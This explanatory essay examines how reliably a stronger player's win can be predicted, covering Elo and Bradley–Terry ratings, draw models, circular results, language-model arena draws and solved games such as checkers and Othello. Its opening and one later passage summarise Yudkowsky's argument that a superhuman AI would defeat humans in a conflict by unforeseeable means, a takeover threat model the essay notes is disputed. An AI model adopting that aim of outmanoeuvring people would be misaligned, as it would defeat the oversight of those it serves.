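# How far a stronger player's win can be predicted: ratings, draws, luck and skill ceilings

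## The claim that a winner can be predicted without predicting the moves

In a contest of skill, an observer can often name the likely winner without knowing how they will win. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess cannot guess a world champion's next move, but would still bet on the champion against a club player. How safe such a bet is depends on the contest. Statisticians have studied this question through rating systems and game theorists through the structure of games, while programmers have matched chess and poker programs against each other and against people. The question also matters to writers on artificial intelligence (AI), because part of the case for fearing a machine more capable than any human is the expectation that it would win a conflict by means nobody could foresee.

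Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, explained the reasoning behind that expectation in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). His example is a game between Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, and "Mr. G", an invented grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their levels of skill apart. To predict either man's next move, he would choose the best move he could find, so he would predict the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player then seems to have no content, because it never changes which move he expects.

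For Yudkowsky, to believe that Kasparov is the better player is to predict that the final position will be a win for Kasparov, not a draw or a win for Mr. G. (He treats resignation as a move that leads to a lost position.) The strength of the belief is the probability he assigns to a Kasparov win. The prediction is vague because a vast number of final positions would satisfy it, but a vast number would also refute it.

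Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) describes a thought experiment in which he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make in any position, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. In any given position, his forecast is the same for the computer as for Kasparov. Yet he expects to beat the computer easily, while the real Kasparov would "crush me like a bug". If the computer makes a move he thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, whereas if Kasparov makes it, Yudkowsky has probably missed something.

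Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, draws the same contrast and explains it. The name honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write the story of a character with superhuman intelligence. The entry's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s, which plays whichever move has the highest estimated chance of winning. If it plays a move the observer thought unlikely, that move had a higher estimate than every alternative, including the observer's favourite, so it is probably stronger than the observer supposed. An observer with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to its end, and the forecast of the moves would then determine the forecast of the result. Nobody has that power, so an observer's forecast of the result can differ from the one their forecast of the moves implies.

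Dennett (1971) had made a related point about chess computers long before. *Intentional Systems* distinguished three ways of predicting what a machine will do: from the physics of its parts, from its program, or from its goals and information, assuming it will do whatever is most rational given both. The best chess programs of the day were already too complex to predict in the first two ways, so a human opponent did best to work out the most rational move and expect that. This method still predicts moves, and Dennett noted that it fails when the predictor is worse than the machine at finding the best one. Yudkowsky starts from that case and argues that an observer too weak to find the best move can still predict a result from the player's goal, assuming the player is competent.

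### What the observer has to know

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he expects to arrive, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. Astronomers need to know where the planets are now to forecast their positions, but Yudkowsky can predict his arrival without knowing where the drive begins. He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the streets and plans well enough to get him there.

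The prediction depends heavily on knowing the friend's goal. An equally good driver who wanted the passenger to miss the flight would bring that about just as reliably, through turns that looked no stranger. Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008) gives a chess example in which someone who does not know which colour Kasparov is playing cannot say whether White or Black will win. This is different from expecting a draw, because the observer is still sure that Kasparov will win.

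Nobody is trying to make the car late on the drive, but a chess player has an opponent who is trying to win. Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. The players compete for a single point, which goes to the winner or is split equally in a draw. Similarly, two poker players who each bring $100 to the table can only move the same $200 back and forth. Much of life is not zero-sum, since both parties to a trade can gain and both sides in a war can end up poorer. In a zero-sum game, the opponent wants the exact opposite result, so a player's competence alone is not enough to justify predicting a win. The player has to be more competent than the opponent.

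Yudkowsky allowed for this in *Aiming at the Target*. He wrote that against a powerful enemy, he might expect even a very intelligent agent to end up with a bad outcome, but he would still expect it to "lose less badly" than a less intelligent one. This claim is more modest than the one about Kasparov, because it compares two agents in the same situation and doesn't predict who wins. A reader objected in the comments that an ability to steer events could equally describe wealth and power. Someone replied that the more intelligent of two agents with equal resources gets more done, but a stupid agent with far better technology dominates a clever one without it. The rules of chess keep resources equal by starting both sides with the same sixteen pieces.

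### Three statements about the stronger side

Someone who says that the stronger player will win may mean any of the following:

- The stronger side scores better on average.
- The stronger side wins this game, in the sense that a win is more likely than not.
- The stronger side wins nearly always.

Kasparov's 1995 title defence against Viswanathan Anand, then ranked fourth in the world, shows how much a player's average score can differ from the share of games he wins. Kasparov won four games, lost one and drew thirteen. With a win counted as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, he scored 10½ points from 18 games, an average of 0.58 per game. The expected score is the same kind of average, calculated in advance for a long series of games. The draw rate, the share of games that end with no winner, was 72%. Kasparov was better on average and won the match, but a spectator who bet on him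 to win each game would have lost fourteen of the eighteen bets.

Kasparov's whole career shows a milder form of the same gap. The *Garry Kasparov* page of the games database chessgames.com lists 688 wins, 107 losses and 705 draws in serious play. It gives him an "overall winning percentage" of 69.4, but that is his average score, with draws counted as half a win. He won 46% of the 1,500 games. Most of the rest were draws, and he won 87% of the 795 games that weren't. A player can therefore be far better than his opponents on average and still win fewer than half his games. The record doesn't give his chances against any particular Mr. G, because it goes back to 1973, when he turned ten, and mixes opponents of many strengths.

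The arithmetic behind this is short. If *w* is the chance of a win and *d* the chance of a draw, then

expected score = *w* + *d*/2

and the chance of a win is the expected score minus half the draw rate. An expected score of 0.75 could belong to a player who wins three games in four and loses the rest, or to one who wins half the games and draws the other half. At 0.60 the chance of a win may be anything from 20% to 60%. Only near the top does the range close up: a player who expects 0.99 must win at least 98 games in a hundred. A better average therefore supports "nearly always" only when it is a very much better average, or when draws are impossible and the average is high.

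*Belief in Intelligence* predicts a win in a particular game, counting a draw as a failure, but Yudkowsky gives no probability for it. A champion playing another grandmaster may well be less likely than not to win a given game. Kasparov playing Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games a year, would surely win "nearly always". The reasoning is the same in both cases and only the gap in skill differs, so the argument alone is not enough to determine how much confidence a given gap deserves. That requires a measure of the gap, such as the Elo rating, which converts a difference in playing strength into an expected score.

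Even people who argue carefully can confuse an expected score with a chance of winning. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky's 2025 parable, a player named Mr. Humman puts his chances against an International Master at 40%. A young woman replies that 40–60 odds against an opponent rated 2400 would require a rating of 2330, and she offers him a bet on whether he will win. A player rated 2330 would have an expected score of 40%, but part of that score would come from draws, so he would win fewer than 40 games in a hundred.

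The strongest version of the claim comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish 17, whose moves a human opponent cannot predict but whose victory is easy to predict. It then extends the point to AI systems acting in the world, arguing that the smarter the system is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. Stockfish does nearly always beat an ordinary human on equal terms. But the extension to AI also depends on skill leading to success as reliably in the world as it does in chess, which other writers dispute.

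### Draws, chance, hidden information and the ceiling on skill

Draws give the weaker side a second way to avoid defeat. If only the two kings are left on the board, neither side can give checkmate, so the game is a draw even if one player is the world champion and the other is a beginner. A weaker player who can steer the game towards such positions can avoid losing without outplaying the opponent. Between near equals, draws can postpone a result almost indefinitely. When Kasparov first challenged Anatoly Karpov for the title, in September 1984, the first player to win six games would win the match. After five months and 48 games, 40 of them draws, neither had won six, and the president of the World Chess Federation stopped the match.

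However intelligent someone is, they will call a fair coin toss correctly only half the time on average. Most games of chance leave some room for skill. Imagine one in which a coin toss settles half the rounds and the better player always wins the other half. The better player then wins 75% of rounds, which is well short of nearly always. The same player wins 84% of matches played as best of three rounds, and 93% as best of seven. Over a long enough series, the better player is almost certain to win more rounds, but a contest that happens only once remains much less predictable.

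Chess has no dice, but its players vary from day to day. In the parable, Mr. Humman loses to Mr. Chimzee after a bad night's sleep and concludes that ratings are worthless. The young woman answers that, with sleep and everything else taken into account, he beats Mr. Chimzee 75% of the time. He also wrongly blames luck for his defeat by the visiting master, because he did not see the loss of his last rook coming. The master had seen weaknesses all over Mr. Humman's position and had held back to make the game last longer. A winner may be able to see well in advance what looks like an accident to the loser, so a list of "unlucky" defeats will overstate the role of chance.

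Hidden information means facts that one side has and the other lacks. Chess has none, because both players see the whole board. Suppose one player hides a coin in one fist and the other guesses which. A shrewd guesser may do well against a hider with habits, such as switching hands too regularly. But if the hider picks the hand by tossing the coin first, there are no habits to find, and even the best guesser is right half the time. Similarly, a poker player can make the best decision that the visible facts allow and still lose to a hand the opponent already held. Unlike the result of a future toss, though, a hidden fact already exists, so a side that is good at finding things out can sometimes learn it. With a mirror behind the hider, for example, the guesser would always win.

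The last obstacle is a ceiling on useful skill, a level beyond which playing better no longer improves the result. The ceiling in tic-tac-toe is very low, because correct play by both sides always produces a draw and takes only an afternoon to learn. Arbital's entry makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that the observer may already know the best play, in which case no player, however intelligent, can improve on it or surprise the observer. Game theorists have also worked out perfect play for some much larger games. Skill still matters below the ceiling, and an expert at tic-tac-toe will beat a beginner who marks the wrong square. But a careful ten-year-old soon learns to avoid such mistakes, and then the expert can no longer win.

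## How rating systems turn a skill gap into a chance of winning

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a rating system that the United States Chess Federation introduced in 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970, and organisers of many other games and sports have since copied it. The formula that converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score comes from a simpler model in which every contest ends in a win or a loss.

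### From relative strength to the Elo formula

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that model in 1952. Each competitor has a strength, which is a positive number. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

chance that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If player A has strength *a* and player B has strength *b*, the odds on A, meaning A's chance of winning divided by B's, are *a*/*b*. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Odds multiply along a chain of players. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, then A is a 9-to-1 favourite against C.

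Logarithms turn these ratios into differences, which are easier to use in a published list. The statistician Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes each strength as *e*^θ, where θ (theta) may be any number, positive or negative. The odds on A are then *e*^(θA − θB), and

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θA − θB))

An Elo rating *R* is θ in larger units, with a different starting point:

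*R* = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ = 1500 + 173.72 × θ

If A's rating is *d* points above B's, the odds on A come to 10^(*d*/400). Turning the odds back into a chance gives the Elo formula:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating gap *d* | Odds on the higher-rated player | *E* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

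Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The 400 is a convention, and FIFA, which governs international football, uses 600 instead (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019, *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*). A 100-point gap gives an expected score of 0.59 on FIFA's scale, compared with 0.64 on the 400-point scale.

Elo treated skill as the average of a player's performances, which vary from game to game, and assumed that whoever performs better on the day wins. Berg shows in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that this model gives the formula above if every player's performances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread. Under this model, a player rated 2500 performs at a level between 2229 and 3049 in about 95% of games, and a player rated 2000 outperforms them about once in 19 games. Elo's original version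 used the ordinary symmetrical bell curve, which gives very similar numbers.

The formula never gives certainty, because *E* approaches 1 as the gap grows but does not reach it. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) include a table for converting a player's score into a rating difference. For a perfect score the difference is "necessarily indeterminate", but the table lists it as 800 points by convention. Someone who has won all ten games against an opponent might be 800 points stronger or 3,000. Estimates for very large gaps therefore depend on the players in between. The formula can give odds for Kasparov against an occasional player he has never met, as long as a chain of opponents connects them and odds really do multiply along that chain.

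### Updating a rating after a game

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual result *S* (1, ½ or 0) and the expected score:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

The constant *K* controls how fast ratings move. Berg reports that FIDE uses 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players above 2400. Suppose *K* is 20 and a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, so that *E* is 0.64. If the favourite wins, they gain 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points and the opponent loses the same number, so their ratings become 1607.2 and 1492.8. The favourite drops 12.8 points after a loss and 2.8 after a draw, because half a point is less than the 0.64 that the favourite should average.

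If the favourite does average 0.64 against this opponent, the gains and losses cancel out over time. If the favourite has improved and now averages 0.76, their rating rises by about 2.4 points a game at first, and the gap keeps growing until it reaches 200. Ratings therefore drift towards values at which the formula's predictions match the players' average results.

Elo justified this rule by common sense, but it also has a statistical basis. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the ratings that make the observed results as probable as possible. After a win, the logarithm of the result's probability is ln *E*, which rises at a rate of 1 − *E* as the gap in θ widens. After a loss it is ln(1 − *E*), which changes at a rate of −*E*. In both cases the rate is *S* − *E*, so Elo's update is a small step in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights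 into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the update matches this rate exactly only for the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

A rating is an estimate, and it can be a poor one if a player has few results. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national teams and found that the vast majority of the ratings had not yet settled. Because part of any rating gap between two teams is error, he recommends adjusting the curve that converts the gap into a chance of winning before using such ratings for prediction.

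### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a player, that only the difference between two players' numbers matters, and that the same curve applies at every level of play. A player rated 2400 should therefore score as well against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 does against one rated 1600. One reason to doubt this is that stronger players may be more consistent, which would narrow the spread of their performances. Berg raises this possibility but still finds the formula a fairly good approximation for tournament players.

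Predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 200 points to everyone's rating would change none of them, and a rating list cannot show whether players in general have improved. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found what looks like such an improvement. Using a database of 3.9 million games, they compared tournament games from before the Covid pandemic (March 2015 to February 2020) with games from after it (September 2021 to November 2023). The draw rate rose from about 24% to 28%, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. The rise was about as large among pairs of players who had met in both periods with the same colours. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 before it, and those rated 1700 drew about as often as earlier players rated 1906.

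The most likely cause is Stockfish 12, a chess program released in September 2020 that was much stronger than its predecessors and free for players to study with. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on moves or preparation, so the evidence is mainly the timing. White and Black both won less often, by 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points, so expected scores barely changed and the rating system had almost nothing to correct. The same rating gap therefore gave a smaller chance of winning in 2022 than in 2019. In Go, where draws almost never happen, a similar improvement shared by all players might not affect results at all.

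### Results that run in a circle

A single rating per player cannot describe results that run in a circle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%, with no draws. If all three pairs play equally often, the players end up with equal ratings, and the formula gives each of them a 50% chance in every game, although the favourite in each pair actually wins 75% of the time.

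Ratings also depend on who plays whom. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that Elo ratings still have a single equilibrium when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, but that a different schedule of games can move it. Suppose each of these favourites wins three games out of four, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points. If A and C both play only B, A settles 191 points above B and 382 above C. The formula then gives A a 90% chance of beating C, but A would win only a quarter of those games. If A and B both play only C, B settles 382 points above A, even though A beats B three times out of four.

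A single rating per player can mislead even when no players beat each other in a circle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a game with three players in which the first is slightly better than both of the others and the second nearly always beats the third. Suppose the first player wins 55% of games against each opponent, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, the second player collects the most wins and ends up about 77 points above the first. The formula then gives the first player a 39% chance against the second, when the true figure is 55%. The error arises because the formula requires the first player's odds against the third to equal the first's odds against the second multiplied by the second's odds against the third, and in this game they don't.

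*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory (2023)* cites studies that found circular results, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, among Go programs and in records of human chess. *Re-evaluating Evaluation (2018)* proves that ordinary ratings, which give each player a single number, can reproduce a set of winning chances only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every circle of players. One way to handle other cases, which the paper adopts, is to give each player additional numbers that capture how they fare against particular kinds of opponent.

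More complex rating systems need a lot of games to estimate their extra numbers. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested data from eight contests, including chess, Go and tennis, and found that none fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Even so, simple ratings like Elo's predicted results better than the more complex systems in six of the eight. The complex systems did best in Hearthstone, a card game whose data covered only 27 competitors with more than 4,600 games each. In most contests people play far fewer games, so a rating gap is usually the best available guide. But a rating reflects a player's average results against the opponents they happened to meet, so a bet on the higher-rated player is less safe if someone has chosen an opponent whose style troubles that player.

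### How draws limit the measured gap

In a game without draws, *E* is the chance of winning. If draws are possible, *E* is only the expected score, and the chance of winning is *E* − *D*/2, where *D* is the draw rate. The ratings alone do not give this chance, because Elo's system has no separate formula for draws. FIDE's regulations confusingly call the expected score a "scoring probability". Counting a draw as half a win has spread well beyond chess. *ArtifactArena (2026)*, a tournament that compares AI models by the things they design, does this and describes a 400-point gap as odds of 10 to 1.

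The chance of losing is 1 − *E* − *D*/2, which cannot be negative, so *E* can be no higher than 1 − *D*/2. If 95% of games end in draws, a favourite who wins all the others scores only 52.5%. The rating gap that corresponds to this score is

400 × log₁₀(0.525 / 0.475) ≈ 17 points

When 95% of games are drawn, the results cannot support a larger rating gap, however much better the favourite is. The table shows the limit for other draw rates.

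| Draw rate | Highest possible expected score | Largest gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
| 72% | 0.64 | about 100 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 95% | 0.525 | 17 |
| 99% | 0.505 | 3 |

Kasparov and Anand drew 72% of the games in their 1995 match, so even if Kasparov had won all the others, his score would have corresponded to a rating gap of only about 100 points. His actual score of 10½ out of 18 corresponds to a gap of just under 60.

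A small gap at the top of a rating list can therefore mean either that two players are almost equally skilled or that one is much better but can rarely turn the advantage into a win. Someone betting on a single game can mostly ignore the difference, because the favourite is unlikely to win either way, but someone trying to infer skill from results, or to guess how the two players would do in a game with fewer draws, needs to know which explanation is right.

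### Giving draws their own formula

Elo's update rule counts draws without any stated formula for how often they occur. Szczecinski and Djebbi worked out which formula would make the rule an exact form of maximum likelihood estimation. They found that the chances would have to be

win = *E*², draw = 2*E*(1 − *E*), loss = (1 − *E*)²

These add up to 1, and the expected score, *E*² + *E*(1 − *E*), equals *E*, as it should. It is as if each game had two hidden rounds, the favourite won each with chance *E*, and a player had to win both to win the game. With a 100-point gap, the favourite would win 41% of games, draw 46% and lose 13%. Two equal players would draw half their games, whatever their sport or level. In English Premier League football, only about a quarter of games over ten seasons were draws.

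Roger Davidson had proposed a more flexible formula in 1970. He gave each of the three results a weight, and the chance of a result is its weight divided by the sum of all three:

- A wins: *e*^θA
- B wins: *e*^θB
- draw: ν × *e*^((θA + θB)/2)

The number ν (nu) sets how common draws are. Between equal players the draw rate is ν/(2 + ν), so a value of 0 rules out draws, 0.67 gives 25% and 2 gives 50%. When ν is 2, Davidson's model is the same as the one implicit in Elo's rule, except that its rating scale is twice as wide. Changing ν makes decisive games (those that one side wins) more or less frequent, but the ratio of A's wins to B's is always *e*^(θA − θB), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

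When Szczecinski and Djebbi tried different values for the draw term on the Premier League results, 0.7 and 1 gave much better forecasts than 2. But those forecasts were hardly better than the ones from ordinary Elo ratings with a draw formula added afterwards. The draw term matters more for turning ratings into chances of winning than for ranking the teams.

Evenly matched chess players draw more often the stronger they are, but Davidson's model still gives two equal beginners the same draw rate as two equal grandmasters. In a database of games between players rated 2000 or higher, Berg found that the draw rate between players of similar rating rose from about 35% to 55% as their ratings increased. Glickman found the same trend in 19,453 master games from 1995 to 2007, after allowing for differences in rating. He suggests that strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising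 each other's plans.

His own model lets the draw rate depend on the average strength of the two players. Leaving out the advantage of playing White, the weights are

- A wins: *e*^θA
- B wins: *e*^θB
- draw: *e*^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(θA + θB)/2)

Here β₀ (beta-zero) sets the draw rate between two players rated 1500, for whom θ is 0. The other constant, β₁, sets how quickly draws become more common as strength increases. If β₁ is 0, the model is the same as Davidson's.

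The effect of players' strength on draws is fairly small in ordinary tournament chess. Glickman fitted the full model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019 and estimated β₁ at 0.12. With his fitted values and no advantage for White, the equation gives a draw rate of 24% between two players rated 1500 and 28% between two rated about 1850. Even so, the model fitted the games clearly better when it allowed draws to rise with strength.

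The effect is much larger in correspondence chess, where players may take days over each move and often consult chess programs. The International Correspondence Chess Federation asked Glickman for a new system because draws had kept its top ratings almost unchanged. He fitted the model to 392,658 of its games from 2016 to 2022 and found β₀ = 0.353 and β₁ = 0.570 (Glickman, 2025, *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*). Between two players rated 1500, each side's win has a weight of 1 and a draw has a weight of *e*^0.353, or 1.42, so the draw rate is 1.42/3.42, or 41.6%. Between two players rated 2500, θ is 5.756 for both. Dividing all three weights by *e*^5.756 gives each win a weight of 1 again and a draw a weight of about 38, so the draw rate is 38/40, or 95%.

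In a model where strong players draw more often, a draw is evidence that both players are strong, so Glickman's original update would raise both ratings after a draw between equals. He overrode this because such a draw should leave both ratings unchanged.

The federation adopted the system but not the best-fitting values, which would have pushed many top ratings above 3000. It chose values that give draw rates of 60% at 1500 and 80% at 2500, partly so that members would accept the ratings. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide (2026)* applies the same idea to football, with a draw term that depends on the average strength of the two teams.

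### The same gap at two levels of play

With Glickman's best-fitting values, a 100-point gap can give quite different chances at different levels of play. When a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, their values of θ are 0.576 and 0, which average 0.288. Dividing all three weights by *e*^0.288 leaves 1.33 for a win by the stronger player, 0.75 for a loss and *e*^(0.353 + 0.570 × 0.288) = 1.68 for a draw. The total is 3.76, so the stronger player wins about 35% of games, draws 45% and loses 20%.

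When a player rated 2600 faces one rated 2500, the average θ is 6.044. The weights for a win and a loss are still 1.33 and 0.75, but the weight for a draw is now about 44.7. The stronger player wins about 3% of games, draws 96% and loses 2%.

| | 1600 against 1500 | 2600 against 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player wins | 35% | 2.8% |
| Draw | 45% | 95.6% |
| Stronger player loses | 20% | 1.6% |
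| Wins for each loss | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Expected score | 0.578 | 0.506 |
| Same expected score on the ordinary Elo scale | 54 points | 4 points |
| Games for a 95% chance of being ahead | about 60 | about 770 |

The ratio of wins to losses is the same at both levels because Glickman defined his scale so that a 100-point gap always means 1.78 wins for every loss. On the ordinary Elo scale, a 100-point gap means an expected score of 0.64, which is higher than at either level here.

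The last row of the table comes from a standard approximation. Count the stronger player's lead in a match as wins minus losses. At 1600 against 1500, the lead grows by 0.155 a game on average, which is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. The variance of the result of one game, a measure of how widely results scatter, is

(win + loss) − (win − loss)² = 0.554 − 0.024 = 0.530

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.728. After *n* games, the average lead is 0.155*n* and its standard deviation is 0.728√*n*. Over many games the lead approximately follows a bell curve, and it has a 95% chance of being above zero when its average is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. This means that

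0.155*n* = 1.645 × 0.728√*n*

so √*n* is about 7.7 and *n* is about 60.

At 2600 against 2500, the lead grows by 0.0125 a game, with a standard deviation of 0.211. The same calculation gives a √*n* of about 27.8, so the match needs about 770 games. Both this total and the earlier one treat the lead as continuous and so leave out matches that finish level. Allowing for those matches raises the earlier total to about 66 games and this one to about 850.

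Both matches contain 33 or 34 decisive games, which is how many an advantage of 1.78 to 1 needs to be distinguished from the luck of individual games. The stronger pair must play a far longer match to produce that many.

The contrast depends on the fitted values. With the milder values that the correspondence federation adopted, the stronger player would need about 84 games when rated 1600 against 1500 and about 170 when rated 2600 against 2500. Ordinary tournament chess, where draws increase more slowly with strength, would also show a smaller difference than the table does.

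### Draws between language models

Draws can have causes other than the players' strength. In online arenas for language models, a user types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the user picks the better reply or declares a draw. The arenas rate the models much as a chess federation rates players, so a draw brings two models' ratings closer together.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw in such an arena shows that two models are equally good. They used three datasets, the largest with 106,000 comparisons of 55 models. Between 30% and 40% of the results were draws. They replayed the results in order, predicting each one from the ratings so far, and then did it again without changing any ratings after draws. This made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating system, even though the results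 to be predicted still included draws. Leaving out the same number of results at random did not produce this gain.

They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, grade 3,000 requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were at most about 11% less common in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps.

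An easy request has a low skill ceiling. If two models can both name the capital of France, they will draw on that question however far apart they are on harder ones. A stronger chess player can try to make the game more difficult, but a language model in an arena has to answer whatever the user asks.

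## What theory says about the limits of skill in a game

A rating compares players with one another, so it cannot show how far the best of them are from perfect play. Mathematics can show this for some games. The simplest cases are games like chess and tic-tac-toe, in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, nothing depends on chance and play must end eventually. Every such game has a game value, the result when both sides play perfectly.

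### Working backwards from the final positions

The rules give the result of every final position. The value of any earlier position follows from the values of the positions one move later. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. Repeating this step back to the starting position gives the value of the whole game.

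In tic-tac-toe, number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row. Suppose X opens in the centre (5) and O replies in the middle of the top row (2). X takes the corner at 1, O blocks the diagonal at 9, and X takes 7:

```
X O .
. X .
X . O
```

X now threatens to complete a line at 3 and another at 4. O can block only one, so X wins. A move earlier, X could reach this position by playing 7, so X was already winning. Before that, O could block at 9, which leads to the same loss, or play elsewhere, which loses at once. X was therefore winning as soon as O replied at 2, and by symmetry O also loses by replying on any of the other three edge squares. But if O answers the centre with a corner, the same procedure gives a draw. O will choose a corner, so opening in the centre is worth a draw to X. No other opening is worth more, so the value of tic-tac-toe is a draw.

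*The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) states that in every finite game of this kind, either one player has a winning strategy or both have drawing strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, with a reply to anything the opponent might do. Hamkins points out that "chess is a draw" could mean only that neither side can force a win, or that each side has a plan that never loses. The theorem implies that the two are equivalent in a finite game. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first theorem of this type, about chess, in 1913. Game theorists often credit him with working backwards from the end of the game, but *Trembling hands* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, notes that he did not use that method as such.

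A move can preserve the value of a player's position or, if it is a mistake, lower it. It can never raise the value, because the value already takes the best move into account. If the value of a game is a draw, even the most skilled player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake.

In other games, perfect play by both sides leads to a win for one of them. The first player wins this way in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, and in Go-Moku, or five in a row. If two perfect players took turns to start, each would win every game they started and the match would end level. Even a perfect player would lose when moving second against anyone who had learned the winning plan.

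### What computers have solved

A game is "weakly solved" when researchers know its value and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. It is "strongly solved" when they know the value of every position that can arise. Researchers have proved that the first player can win Hex on large boards, but they don't know a winning strategy, so the game is neither weakly nor strongly solved on those boards.

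Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their programs calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, starting with one piece on the board and adding one at a time. Other programs searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached one of these positions. The forward search needed only about 10¹⁴ positions, because proving that one side can draw requires just one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves.

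Marion Tinsley, a world champion, seems to have come close to the skill ceiling in checkers. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program that grew out of the same project. A perfect program would never have lost to him, but it could have beaten him only when he made a losing mistake.

Othello, a game of flipping discs on an 8 × 8 board, has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023) showed in *Othello is Solved* that the game is a draw under perfect play. He used a strong Othello program to estimate the values of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, then picked out 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would prove the draw. He confirmed all of these estimates by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because his program still has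 to do a lot of calculation in some positions.

Both programs are certain not to lose, but an ordinary strong program could in principle win more games against weak opponents. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their proof may not show how to win after the opponent blunders, and Takizawa does not guarantee that his program will take advantage of a blunder either. He suggests the name "semi-strong solving" for the harder task of always finding the best move, which nobody has yet done for Othello.

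More recent solutions cover smaller games. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) strongly solved Connect Four on its standard board. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved Go on boards of up to 30 points, compared with 361 on a full board. Eleven of those boards had not been solved before under any rules. They used the rule that forbids recreating any earlier position, while most earlier work had used a simpler rule against repetition. On the 4 × 7 board, Black, who moves first, wins by all 28 points under the simpler rule but by only 12 under the stricter one. By contrast, *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) shows that the value of chess would stay the same if its rules on repeated positions were removed or made stricter.

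Nobody knows what the result of chess would be under perfect play. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions at between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, and checkers has only about the square root of that number. Most strong players believe that chess is a draw, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in 1889 that all experts conceded it. Experts also guessed correctly that checkers and Othello were draws. Draws become more common as players get stronger, reaching about 95% between the top engines according to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026). This is good evidence but not proof, because two engines with the same weakness could keep drawing from positions that a perfect player would win.

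### The draw margin

Players often say that White has a slight advantage, although with perfect play every chess position is won, drawn or lost. A slight advantage can be understood as using up part of the opponent's draw margin, which is how much a side can err or start behind and still draw with correct play. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that Black can waste one move early on and probably still draw, but should lose after wasting a second.

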